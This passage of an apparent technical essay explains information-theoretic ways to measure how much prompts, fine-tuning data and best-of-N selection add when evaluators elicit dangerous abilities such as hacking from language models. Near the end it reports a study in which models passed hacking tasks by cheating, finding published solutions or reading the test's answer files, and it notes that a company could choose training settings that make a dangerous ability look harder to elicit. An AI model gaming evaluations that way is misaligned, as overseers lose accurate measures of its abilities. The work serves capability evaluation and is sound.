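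Xie and colleagues tested the ratio, φ, on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, with 2,000 originals of each. They asked language models either to polish the full original or to write a new text from only a summary, a title or a few words naming the subject. They did not test poems with the subject alone. For all four kinds of text, φ fell as the input contained less of the original. They also report φ for two requests from real conversations with ChatGPT: 92.86% for a request to edit a text and 16.14% for a request to write something new.

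Human judges agreed with the ratio φ on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of texts, but the study's design made agreement more likely. The texts in each pair differed in φ by more than 0.1, and the instructions defined human contribution as the share of the output's information that comes from the human. The result therefore supports φ as a measure of that share, but doesn't show that the share is the right thing to measure.

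Another experiment used Llama-3 and Mixtral to calculate φ for texts written by other companies' models, such as GPT-4o, and the values still ranked the levels of human input in the expected order. An outside tester who can't see the original model's probabilities could therefore use a substitute model. This is risky when testing for dangerous abilities. If the tested model has knowledge that the substitute lacks, the substitute may assign the correct answer the same probability with a good hint as without one.

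Xie and colleagues also estimate the minimum human contribution when the input is unknown. They assume that any plausible input would have made the text's tokens fairly likely on average. This caps I(y | x) and so gives a lower bound on φ. The judges agreed with this estimate on 92.87% of the same pairs. An investigator with a dangerous text but no prompt could use the same method, although text that is hard for the model to predict may also have come from a different model.

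φ has a more serious weakness for elicitation because it treats every bit of the output alike. Suppose a model writes a report on a hacking exercise that takes 1,500 bits for the prose and 40 for the code. A prompt that dictates only the code saves 40 of the 1,540 bits, so φ is under 3%, even though the evaluator supplied the whole answer. Longer outputs make this worse, and φ fell when the researchers asked for longer texts from the same titles. Scoring only the code avoids this problem, but φ still doesn't account for how long the model had to reason before it found the answer.

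### Prompt value when the model reasons first

Pass uses the numerator of φ without the division. For a declared output z and a prompt p, the prompt value is

log2( P(z | p) / P(z) )

where P(z | p) is the probability that the model produces z with the prompt and P(z) the probability without it. A prompt that raises the probability of a code from 2^-40 to 2^-10 has a value of 30 bits. A misleading prompt has a negative value, because a model can't be relied on to ignore bad advice. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this value is easy to calculate for anyone who can see the model's token probabilities.

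The formula works for a model that answers immediately. Many current models first generate a long stretch of reasoning, often hidden from the user, and the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning. The true P(z) is an average over every possible line of reasoning, and a very rare one can account for most of it. Suppose a typical run gives the right code a probability of 2^-40, but one run in a billion finds the flaw and then gives the code with near certainty. The average is about 2^-30, and nearly all of it comes from a run that the evaluator will probably never see.

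The probability ratio also doesn't measure the time a hint saves. If a model solves an exercise after 50,000 tokens of reasoning without a hint and after 500 with one, it succeeds either way, so the ratio is close to 1 and the hint appears to have contributed nothing.

To include time, Pass borrows an idea that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's complexity, Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and takes the smallest total:

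Kt(x) = min ( program length + log2 of running time )

Each doubling of the running time thus adds 1 bit. This rate is reasonable because someone who is missing one bit of a program can try both versions in about twice the time. In the earlier example of the two large primes, if each prime has 1,000 binary digits, the running time of a short program that tries every divisor adds about 1,000 bits, so the factors no longer count as almost no information.

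For a reasoning model, the calculation starts with one run. The evaluator cuts the reasoning off after t tokens, makes the model answer, and finds the probability g(t) that the answer is z. The total for that cut is

log2( 1/g(t) ) + log2 κ(t)

where κ(t) is the amount of computation, measured in tokens. The evaluator does this for every possible cut and keeps the smallest total. In the following invented run, reading the exercise and writing the answer cost 64 units, and each token of reasoning costs 1.

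| Reasoning tokens | Computation κ | log2 κ | Probability of the code | Bits for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 6 | 2^-40 | 40 | 46 |
| 960 | 1,024 | 10 | 2^-20 | 20 | 30 |
| 4,032 | 4,096 | 12 | 1/4 | 2 | 14 |
| 16,320 | 16,384 | 14 | 1/2 | 1 | 15 |

The best of these cuts is at 4,032 tokens, with a total of 14 bits. Reasoning past that point makes the code twice as likely but takes four times as much compute.

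The total varies between runs of the same model, so Pass takes the median over many runs. The full prompt value is the median without the prompt minus the median with it. If the medians are 14 and 11 bits, the full prompt value is 3 bits. One lucky run in a billion has no effect on either median.

These bits translate directly into the resources needed to get the output. If an attempt uses κ units and succeeds with probability g, success takes 1/g attempts on average, so the expected total is κ/g units. At the best cut in the table, that is 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 units, or 2^14, and the exponent is exactly the table's total in bits. A prompt value of b bits therefore means that getting the output without the prompt typically takes 2^b times as many units. A 3-bit prompt saves a factor of 8, and a 10-bit prompt a factor of about 1,000. The calculation assumes that each attempt repeats the same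 reasoning and only the answer varies, so it only approximates what a user would need if they started afresh each time.

The median is a questionable choice for safety because an attacker can run the model repeatedly and needs only one success. If a prompt raises the share of successful runs from 0 to 5%, the median may barely change. Pass's definition also works with other points in the distribution, such as the best fifth of runs, and an evaluator should report several of them.

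Scoring only a checker's verdict can also leave a prompt without a finite value. The value is then the logarithm of the ratio between the median amounts of computation needed to reach an accepted answer with and without the prompt. If more than half of the runs without the prompt never reach an accepted answer, their median is infinite, and so the prompt has no finite value. This will often happen in evaluations of dangerous abilities. The hacking test avoids the problem if the evaluator scores the code itself, because even a model that has no idea which code is right gives every code some small probability.

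### A test on twelve school problems

Pass tried the measure on twelve problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions. In one problem, the task is to find the total number of birds at a lake over three days, given the number on the first day and the fact that it doubled on the second and fell by 200 on the third. The prompt under test was the first step of the worked solution, which in this problem calculates the second day's number. A small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ran 64 times on each problem with the step and 64 times without it.

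The step went at the start of the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already worked it out. In a preliminary comparison, putting the same step in the user's message had much less effect, possibly because the model then checked it or derived it again. A hint's position can therefore change its value even when its wording, and so its length in bits, stays almost the same.

In six of the twelve problems, the first step had a positive value at all three points that Pass marked in the distribution of runs: the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile. In the other six, the effect was harmful, negligible or mixed, although every step was correct. A step from a human solution may be redundant for the model or lead it towards a worse continuation. On some problems, the same step reduced compute use in the runs that needed less and increased it in the runs that needed more, or the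 reverse.

The experiment also shows why the simple probability ratio isn't enough. In five of the six problems where the step clearly helped, it made the right answer less likely when the model had to answer at once, so the ratio would have given the step a negative value. When the model had time to reason, it reached the answer sooner with the step than without it.

The result also depended on how much weight the calculation gave to reasoning. The main calculation gave a token the model generated 32 times the weight of one it only had to read. When the whole line of reasoning got the lower weight instead, the value of several steps fell close to zero, which suggests that they had mostly saved the model time. Other steps kept much of their value, so they probably led the model to a better line of reasoning.

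Twelve problems are enough to illustrate the method but too few to show how often hints help in general. Pass's error bound implies that 64 runs give at least a 97% chance that both measured medians lie between the true 30th and 70th percentiles, but that range can be wide. The problems also came from GSM8K's published training set, so the model may have seen some of them before.

### Why a 60-bit prompt can be worth 300 bits

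Suppose a model has a probability of 2^-310 of writing a particular page of instructions without a prompt, and a 60-bit phrase raises it to 2^-10. The prompt value is 300 bits, five times the length of the phrase. The phrase can't contain the page, so it must work as a key. Pass notes that even a single token can be worth hundreds of bits, and compares the effect to a short key that unlocks a long encrypted message.

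A full account gives the phrase much less credit. One way to specify the page z, given the weights θ, is to write out the prompt p and then specify the page given that prompt. This can't be shorter than the best description, so

K(z | θ) ≤ K(p | θ) + K(z | p, θ) + c

where c is a small constant for joining the two parts. Moving one term to the other side gives

K(z | θ) − K(z | p, θ) ≤ K(p | θ) + c

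The left side is the number of bits the prompt saves, and the right side, apart from the constant, is at most the length of the prompt. In the example, describing the phrase takes 60 bits, and describing the page takes another 10 once the phrase is known. The page's complexity given the weights is therefore at most about 70 bits, not 310, and the phrase can save at most about 60.

The two results differ because they compare the prompt with different alternatives. Pass's measure compares it with running the same model without any prompt, though the model may reason for longer. The full account allows any program that uses the weights, including one that first writes a prompt. Someone who could only rerun the model without a prompt would need about 2^300 times as much computation as someone who already had the phrase. Someone who tried every 60-bit phrase would need at most about 2^60 times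 as much, provided they could recognise the right page. That is about 2^70 attempts, because even the right phrase produces the page only about once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker can write prompts, so 60 bits is the better estimate of what they are missing.

The larger number is still useful, because a value far above the prompt's length shows that most of the output came from somewhere other than the prompt. The source is usually the weights, although it could also be a simple rule, as in counting to 1,000. A large value isn't necessarily alarming. "Answer in French" is a very short instruction that can make a particular French paragraph hundreds of bits more likely, which shows only that the model knows French.

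The opposite result is harder to interpret. If the value is below the prompt's length, the prompt may have supplied everything, or it may be a short key surrounded by unnecessary words. The evaluator can try to tell these apart by cutting the prompt down. Some invented cases show the possibilities:

| Prompt | Length | Value | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted laboratory protocol | 12,000 bits | 1,140 bits | The prompt could have supplied the whole output |
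| Key phrase | 60 bits | 300 bits | Most of the output came from the weights |
| Page of encouragement | 1,000 bits | 0 bits | The prompt had no effect |
| Misleading hint | 50 bits | −15 bits | The prompt made the task harder |

In a test of a general skill, the evaluator also has to avoid counting the same prompt more than once. Suppose the 800-bit prompt is worth 20 bits on each of the 100 hacking exercises. Those values add up to 2,000 bits, but the evaluator wrote the prompt only once, so in the full account it counts for at most 800 bits over the whole test, or 8 per exercise. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise count everything added to the weights once, as part of a single program for the whole task.

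### When the prompt is the whole program

A prompt can also supply nearly all of a capability. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models) of fixed size can compute any computable function when given the right prompt for it. This transformer is also nearly as efficient as the whole class of transformers of unlimited size.

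In such a case the prompt is a program and the model only runs it. The Python interpreter can run a hacking program, but the knowledge of how to hack is in the program. If the model in the hacking test were a pure interpreter, its weights would hold almost no information about the task. The shortest prompt that reached the 60% pass mark would then be about as long as the shortest program that reached it without the model, and C(T_δ | θ) would be close to C(T_δ).

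The proof concerns a specially constructed transformer, but commercial models, which learn their weights from data, can also follow long procedures. An evaluator could write twenty pages of exact instructions for finding one type of flaw, and a model that knew nothing about security might still carry them out. The claim that some prompt would make a model dangerous therefore means little unless it specifies a maximum prompt length.

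Yu and colleagues prove that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted in ordinary text to give every possible set of answers if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. This doesn't contradict the Turing-completeness result, which sets no such limit on the prompt. They also find that a model that fails a long task without a prompt will probably still fail with one much shorter than the task, and that a prompt much longer than the task will probably make the model give the same reply to every question of the same length that ends in the same token.

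These results hold with high probability under the paper's mathematical assumptions, but a trained model may behave differently. If real models do behave as the results describe, the solved exercise that raised a model from zero to fifteen successes out of twenty would be an exception to the rule about short prompts, because the exercise only has to select a method the model already has.

Yu and colleagues also work out when a prompt that succeeds on a sample of questions will succeed on new ones. Ignoring smaller factors, the number of questions in the sample must exceed the length of the prompt. The hacking test has 100 exercises and a 250-token prompt. If the evaluator adjusted the wording until the model passed those exercises, the theorem does not guarantee that the prompt would work on others, even though 800 bits are too few to contain the list of codes.

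## Measuring what fine-tuning supplied

The evaluator in the hacking test also fine-tuned the model on 40 worked examples, each a flawed program followed by a solution. Unlike a prompt, the effect of fine-tuning can't be read directly, because it is spread over thousands or billions of weights. Three measures express the evaluator's contribution in bits: the compressed length of the training data, the size of the change to the weights, and excess description length (EDL), which estimates how much the model learned that helps it with new examples. For a single training run, the largest of these can be a million times the smallest.

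### The compressed training data

Anyone who has the original weights, the training data and the training procedure can repeat the fine-tuning exactly. The data therefore fully describe what the evaluator added, and the model itself can compress them. Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", compresses the data while the model is still learning. Donoway and colleagues explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who have identical copies of the original model and have agreed on every detail of the training. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers.

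1. Both copies of the model assign probabilities to the possible answers to the first question.
2. Alice uses these probabilities to encode the true answer, which takes log2(1/p) bits if the model gave it probability p.
3. Bob decodes the answer with the same probabilities from his own copy.
4. Both train their copies on the answer in the same way, so the copies stay identical.
5. They go on to the next question, which the improved model can usually answer in fewer bits.

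Bob ends up with Alice's fine-tuned model without her sending any weights. The number of bits she sends is the sum of the model's losses on the examples the first time each one appears in training, which an ordinary training log already records. Later passes through the data add nothing to the total because Bob already has the answers.

Suppose the 40 solutions contain 6,000 tokens, and the model's loss averages 0.8 bits per token when it first meets them. Alice then sends

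6,000 × 0.8 = 4,800 bits.

The same number of random tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary would take about 94,000.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this kind of coding to turn fine-tuning data into part of a program. The program decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. It has to contain the questions as well as the answers, since it has no other source for them. If the evaluator wrote the 40 flawed programs specially, at 500 tokens each and 1.5 bits per token, they would add 30,000 bits, more than six times as much as the solutions. The total of 4,800 bits is therefore complete only if the questions don't have to be counted. The rest of this example assumes that the evaluator took the first 40 programs in a public collection and declared before the test that the collection would not be counted.

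The compressed size of the fine-tuning data is the natural measure when the dataset is small and the training is repeatable. The total depends on the training settings, and an evaluator who tries many settings and keeps the best also adds bits by making that selection.

### The changed weights

Alice could instead send the new weights. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, so evaluators often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. For each large weight matrix, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, but its smallest possible LoRA adapter, with a rank of 1, contains only 8,192.

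Even so, adapters are large compared with the data used to train them. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) puts a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters at about 40 million parameters, or 640 million bits at 16 bits each. If the evaluator had used such an adapter in the hacking test, Alice would need over 100,000 times as many bits to send Bob the adapter as to send him the answers from which he could rebuild it.

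Compression only partly closes this gap. Some researchers have compressed the difference between an original and a fine-tuned model to about 1 bit per parameter with little loss of performance. For the smallest model that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested, that would still be about 3 billion bits, compared with about 30 million bits for their largest dataset.

The size of the change is more useful when a tester has the adapter but not the data behind it, or when the adapter is tiny. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) tests how tiny it can be by training only a few randomly chosen parameters and measuring how much this closes the gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. If a model scores 20% before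 fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, closing half of the gap means scoring 50%.

An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed. This held across model families, sizes and types of task, including for models that reason before they answer. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters come to 1,600 bits. This total leaves out the parameters' locations because they were chosen at random, and Bob can reproduce a random choice from a short seed. If the experimenters had instead picked the best 100 parameters in a model with 7 billion, Alice would need about 33 more bits per parameter to specify its location.

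*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a short list of numbers and uses fixed random matrices to turn it into a change to every layer. Training just 13 numbers, or 208 bits, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. So few bits can't store the answers or teach the model arithmetic, so nearly all of the mathematics must already have been in the model.

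This result has two caveats. The 91% came from reinforcement learning, and ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters, so the number of parameters a model seems to need depends on the training method. The starting score also varies with the test set-up. In another comparison in the paper, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so part of the gain from 76% may have come from learning the answer format the test required.

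### How much an adapter can hold

Counting 16 bits for every parameter gives a safe upper bound, but training rarely uses all that space. Tan and colleagues measured how much it uses by training adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048, each sequence contains exactly 704 bits, and a model's general skill can't help predict them because the tokens are random. If the trained model needs only 500 bits to encode a sequence, it must have memorised the other 204.

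On a small language model, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) had earlier reported a similar figure of 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits. Adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of about the same size on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

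These rates show how large an adapter must be to store the answers to the hacking test. The list of 60 codes takes at least 2,070 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter it needs about 1,000 parameters. But the rates are lower bounds, since a better training method might store more, so only an adapter with fewer than about 130 parameters of 16 bits each is certain to be too small.

A large adapter may still contain very little information. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter of 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions, which raised the model's accuracy from 77% to about 95%. They then compared how well the fine-tuned model encoded those 2,000 answers and 2,000 unseen ones, correcting for any difference in difficulty between the two sets. The adapter had stored only about 193 bits specific to its training examples, though it had room for 4.4 million at 2 bits per parameter.

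### Excess description length

The compressed data include details that can't help with anything else. A solution in the hacking test might contain an arbitrary variable name, and the exercise's random code is no use on another exercise. Alice has to send all of this, but a model that learns the general method gains nothing from it. EDL removes it by subtracting what the answers would still take to encode once training is over:

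EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i when the model first processes it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

Suppose a model meets four examples with losses of 6.0, 2.0, 1.2 and 1.0 bits, and its final test loss is 1.0 bit. Alice sends 10.2 bits in all. Four new answers would still take 4 × 1.0 = 4.0 bits, so

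EDL = 10.2 − 4.0 = 6.2 bits.

Adding up how far each loss was above the final level (5.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0) gives the same total. On a graph of the first pass through the data, EDL is the area between the training curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

Donoway and colleagues prove several properties, each of which needs conditions:

- **EDL is zero or more on average** if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source and no training step is expected to make the model worse on new examples. Training for too long or in steps that are too large can break this condition. A negative EDL then means that the model predicts new examples worse at the end than it did, on average, during the first pass.
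- **A single measurement is noisy.** The typical error grows with the square root of n, so relative to the size of the dataset it shrinks as examples are added. With only 40 examples, the evaluator should repeat the training with different samples or orders and report the spread.
- **EDL approaches an older measure**, surplus description length, as the dataset grows, provided the final model approaches the best loss that its type of model could reach. The older measure subtracts this best possible loss, which nobody usually knows. EDL uses the loss the model actually reached, so an evaluator can calculate it.

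EDL per example also gives a lower bound on how much the model improved. In the small case, the loss fell by 5.0 bits per example, from 6.0 to 1.0. The average loss during the first pass was 2.55 bits, so EDL per example was 2.55 − 1.0 = 1.55 bits, which is the total EDL of 6.2 divided by four. This leaves out the 3.45-bit fall from the starting loss to the first-pass average. The paper introduces the relationship as an upper bound on the improvement, but its own equation makes EDL per example a lower bound.

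### Simple cases that show what EDL counts

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show what makes EDL large or small. In the simplest, every training answer is picked at random from 1,024 options, so Alice needs 10 bits for each, or 400 for 40 examples. The model may memorise all of them, but new answers still take 10 bits each, so EDL is 400 − 400 = 0. An evaluator can use this as a check by shuffling the answers among the questions. If EDL stays high, either the measurement is wrong or the model is learning something that doesn't depend on matching answers to questions, such as the answers' format.

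A single example can also identify the rule, as in the earlier case of 1,024 equally plausible rules. If only one of them predicts the answer, Alice needs 10 bits to send it, even if the answer can only be yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit on average, but a very surprising one can carry much more.

For an ideal learner choosing among fixed rules, an answer always takes as many bits to send as the uncertainty it removes, although the paper suggests it can take fewer. The paper's proof assumes that exactly one rule fits the answer and that every possible answer has the same number of rules behind it, so there must be as many answers as rules. The better explanation for the power of one example is that the model can reuse the rule. If each new exercise takes 10 bits without the rule and none with it, the rule saves 10,000 bits over a thousand exercises.

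Rare inputs have the opposite effect. Suppose 2% of exercises involve an obscure chip, and fine-tuning teaches the model a rule that saves 30 bits on each of them. Averaged over all exercises, the saving is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 bits, so EDL will be small even though the model can now attack that chip. This is a serious problem in a safety test, because a power station may use that chip. An evaluator worried about a rare case should measure EDL on that case alone.

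Some tasks need many separate pieces of knowledge. In this toy setup, each example teaches one of K concepts, and the model can't handle a concept until it has seen an example of it. The table uses the paper's formula with 100 concepts, each of which adds 10 bits while it is unknown.

| Training examples | Concepts seen | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 18 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 180 | 83 | 537 bits | 3.0 bits |
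| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 bits | 1.0 bit |

After 20 examples, the model still fails on 82 of the concepts, so its test loss is high and the subtraction removes most of what Alice sent. EDL per example rises as the model learns more of the task, peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, and then falls because most new examples repeat concepts the model has already learned.

The answer format can also distort the results. A model may need a few examples to learn that the solution should end with "The code is" and ten digits. This learning counts towards EDL although it has nothing to do with hacking. The paper recommends scoring only the part of the answer that shows the ability, or teaching the format before measuring.

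### Telling a latent capability from a taught one

A latent capability should need less information from the training data than one the model has to learn from scratch. Experiments in *Bits That Count* (2026) support this. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits in one example produced a large part of a model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

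According to the summary of these experiments by Donoway and colleagues, as the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily when the ability was latent but rose at first when the model had to learn it, as in the table of concepts. This held for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion.

Two controlled tests strengthen the explanation. In one, the experimenters first taught a model a skill that the main task required, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. The main task then showed the pattern of a latent ability and needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. Only the model's earlier knowledge had changed, so task difficulty can't explain the difference. In the other test, they shuffled the answers, and EDL fell almost to zero.

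Donoway and colleagues also found that a small adapter starts to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning when EDL per trained parameter passes a limit, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for a latent ability and more than 1 bit for a taught one. The adapters that Tan and colleagues tested could store at least 2 bits of random data per parameter, so a lack of storage probably doesn't explain the limit for latent abilities. Donoway and colleagues say the theory behind these limits remains an open question.

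For the hacking test, the evaluator would fine-tune fresh copies of the model on 5, 10, 20 and 40 examples. Values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per token would fit a latent ability. But the curve for a taught ability also falls once the model has covered most of the task, so the evaluator may have started with too many examples to see the rise. Learning the format can also cause an early fall. The evaluator therefore needs measurements from very small datasets and should score the codes separately from the text around them.

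Even with good data, someone has to decide where to draw the line between latent and taught capabilities. A model might already know 70 of the 100 concepts in a task, and fine-tuning would bring those out and teach the other 30. Arithmetic divides neatly into skills, so it suits a controlled test, but an attack on a real network may need hundreds of skills that the model knows to different degrees. Reporting the whole curve would be more informative than forcing a label on such a case. If a policy needs a boundary, that boundary could depend on how many examples a likely attacker could collect.

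### What distorts EDL

EDL depends on how the evaluator trains the model, so slower training can make a latent ability look more like a taught one. Suppose a slower training setting gives losses of 6.0, 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0 bits on the four examples from before, and further passes bring the test loss down to the same 1.0. EDL is now 18.0 − 4.0 = 14.0 bits instead of 6.2, although the model, the data and the final performance are the same.

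Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as desirable because training methods differ in how well they use data. That is reasonable for research on training, but a company could choose a slow setting to make a dangerous ability seem harder to bring out. The evaluator should fix the settings in advance, or try an agreed range and publish all the results.

EDL also doesn't count the information in the questions, because Bob has them from the start. An evaluator could put a chapter on hacking into each question and leave only a short code in the answer. The model might learn a great deal from those chapters, but their text would add nothing to EDL. In the hacking test, the model may learn what flaws look like from the flawed programs themselves. Leaving a public collection out of the count makes the accounting clear, but the model may still have learned from it.

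The definition covers only supervised fine-tuning, where someone supplies the answers. It would need further work to cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts.

### From the training log to the weights

Bob's copy ends up with the same weights as Alice's, so the bits she sends must somehow describe the change in those weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a more exact version of this idea. It uses the prequential regret, which is the number of bits Alice sends minus the number the final model would need for the same training answers. EDL differs only in that it subtracts the loss on new examples instead.

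The theorem says that the expected regret is at least as large as the expected description length of the trained weights. This length refers to an ideal code, based on how often the training method would produce each set of weights if the questions stayed the same and the answers varied. Suppose the fine-tuned model in the hacking test has a loss of 0.3 bits per token on its own 40 solutions. The regret is then

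4,800 − 6,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 bits.

A regret of 3,000 bits would mean that the weights take at most 3,000 bits to describe in this ideal code, on average over possible sets of answers, even if the adapter file is 640 million bits long. This supports the view that a huge adapter can contain only a little information from its training. It doesn't give an attacker a 3,000-bit file to download, because nobody could write out the code in practice.

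The theorem applies only if the final model gives the training answers at least as high a probability as someone could by studying the weights with full knowledge of how the training works. This condition can fail if the model has learned its training answers poorly, or if it has memorised them so thoroughly that the weights reveal them. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network.

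Yang and colleagues instead tested whether regret predicts the gap between a network's performance on training and test data. Across 540 image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, regret's correlation with the gap was about 0.92. A second experiment with 99 networks gave similar results, except for three networks that had barely learned the task and had negative regret. They didn't test language models, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to a fine-tuned chatbot.

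### 4,800 bits or 600 bits

If the fine-tuned model's loss on new solutions is 0.7 bits per token, the EDL for the hacking test is

4,800 − 6,000 × 0.7 = 600 bits.

The evaluator supplied 4,800 bits, and the model turned 600 of them into better predictions on new exercises. All 4,800 count toward the upper bound on C(T_δ | θ), because a program that repeats the fine-tuning has to contain them. The 600 bits measure what the model learned, which helps to show whether the ability was latent. Nobody has shown that a 600-bit message would be enough to produce the same model, so an attacker can't count on needing only 600.

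The lookup-table test must also use the larger number, because EDL doesn't count memorised codes, which don't improve predictions on new exercises. The list of codes takes at least 2,070 bits, but the fact that this is more than 600 therefore doesn't prove that the training data were free of answers.

Tan and colleagues showed how easily this can happen. They fine-tuned a model to read facts from short personnel records and hid a few random eight-digit numbers among the training answers. The model reached 100% on new records, so no one could have detected the hidden numbers from its score. After three passes over data in which each number appeared four times, it had stored on average 18.9 of the 26.4 bits in each number. The codes in the hacking test are longer, but an evaluator who repeated them often enough could probably hide them in the same way.

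The data's length can instead overstate what the model learned from it. Forty solutions, each made up of three random 40-bit codes, would also take 40 × 3 × 40 = 4,800 bits, but the model would learn nothing about hacking from them and EDL would be about zero. If the model then passed a test on new exercises, the skill could not have come from those solutions.

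## Measuring what selection and search supplied

The evaluator in the hacking test also kept only the best of 16 attempts at each exercise. In the most extreme case of such selection, the "model" is a program that prints ten random hexadecimal digits at a time. It would need about a trillion tries on average to print the right code for one of the test's exercises. A person who already knows the code could discard every other output and present the match as the program's work. The program contains no information about hacking, so all 40 bits of the code came from the person's selection.

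### How much one choice can add

When an evaluator picks one of N outputs, the choice adds at most log2 N bits, however much the evaluator knows. That is enough to specify the output's position in the list, and anyone who has the list needs only the position to find the output. Choosing among 16 attempts can therefore add only 4 bits, while choosing among a trillion random codes can add about 40, which is the whole answer.

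Probabilities lead to the same limit. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is at most N × p. Keeping the best attempt therefore makes success at most N times as likely. If the attempts are independent, the exact gain is

log2( (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p )

which for 16 attempts gives:

| Success rate of one attempt | Success rate with 16 attempts | Gain |
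|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 4.0 bits |
| 5% | 56% | 3.5 bits |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1.0 bit |

A model that already succeeds half the time can gain only 1 bit, because its success rate can only double.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a tighter limit on the average effect of keeping the highest-scoring of n outputs. The limit is log n − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms, which comes to 2.6 bits for 16 outputs. The average is below 4 bits because the best of 16 outputs is sometimes mediocre, and selection makes a mediocre output less than 16 times as likely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds that an estimate of the average with the same form as this formula can be too high by (n − 1)/n, especially when each output is rare. An evaluator worried about one rare dangerous output should still allow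 for the full 4 bits.

### Who could repeat the choice

Suppose the evaluator has the answers to the hacking test and uses them to pick the matching code from each set of 16 attempts. Over 100 exercises, these choices supply at most 400 bits of information, but they don't help with exercise 101. An attacker with a new target has no list of answers, so they can't repeat the selection.

Now suppose each exercise comes with a public program that accepts only the right code. The evaluator runs it on all 16 attempts and keeps the one the program accepts. An attacker could do the same on any number of new targets with a few lines of code, so the 400 bits are no longer needed. The evaluator has supplied 16 times the computation of a single attempt. Under Levin's measure, which adds 1 bit for each doubling of running time, this also comes to 4 bits, but an attacker can supply these bits by buying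 computation.

Selection in the hacking test therefore adds up to 4 bits per task, and the evaluator should record whether the choice was made with an answer key or a public checker. The score from a single attempt is also worth reporting, because it distinguishes between models that reach the same pass mark with 16 attempts. If a model has a 5.6% chance on every exercise, the 16 attempts raise its score to the 60% pass mark and add 3.4 bits per exercise. They add nothing if the model always solves the same 60 exercises and never solves the others.

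Many dangerous tasks have no public tool for checking results. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns flaws where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Such flaws rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. If a skilled person has to decide which reports are real, that selection counts as human help unless the attacker has someone equally skilled.

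A checker can also accept an attempt that doesn't show the ability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some found published solutions on the internet, and others read the answer files in the test's own infrastructure. Explicit warnings reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. If an evaluator keeps whatever passes out of 16 attempts, the model also gets 16 chances to cheat.

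### Steering a conversation

Suppose a security expert works with a model for 30 turns. At each turn the model suggests four ways to continue, and the expert picks one. Each pick adds at most 2 bits, so the expert adds at most 60 bits while reading 120 suggestions. If the expert had instead let the model finish 120 separate conversations and kept the best, that choice would have added at most 6.9 bits. Matching the 60 bits with a single choice would take about 10^18 finished conversations.

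The expert's written messages also add information, and how much may not be clear from their wording. "Are you sure?" signals a mistake if the expert types it only when the model is wrong, but it gives no information about which replies are wrong if the expert types it after every one.

Pass suggests measuring the person's contribution to a conversation by calculating the value in bits of each human message, given everything that came before it, and adding up the results. He points out that this leaves out the work of composing the messages and the person's ability to adapt to what the model does. Three short corrections might total 20 bits, which is enough to repeat that exact conversation. But in a new conversation the model may make different mistakes, and a novice with a copy of the old corrections would not know what to write.

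### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This resembles repeated selection, except that training stores the improvement in the model's weights. The evaluator may supply only the checker and computing time, and write no answers.

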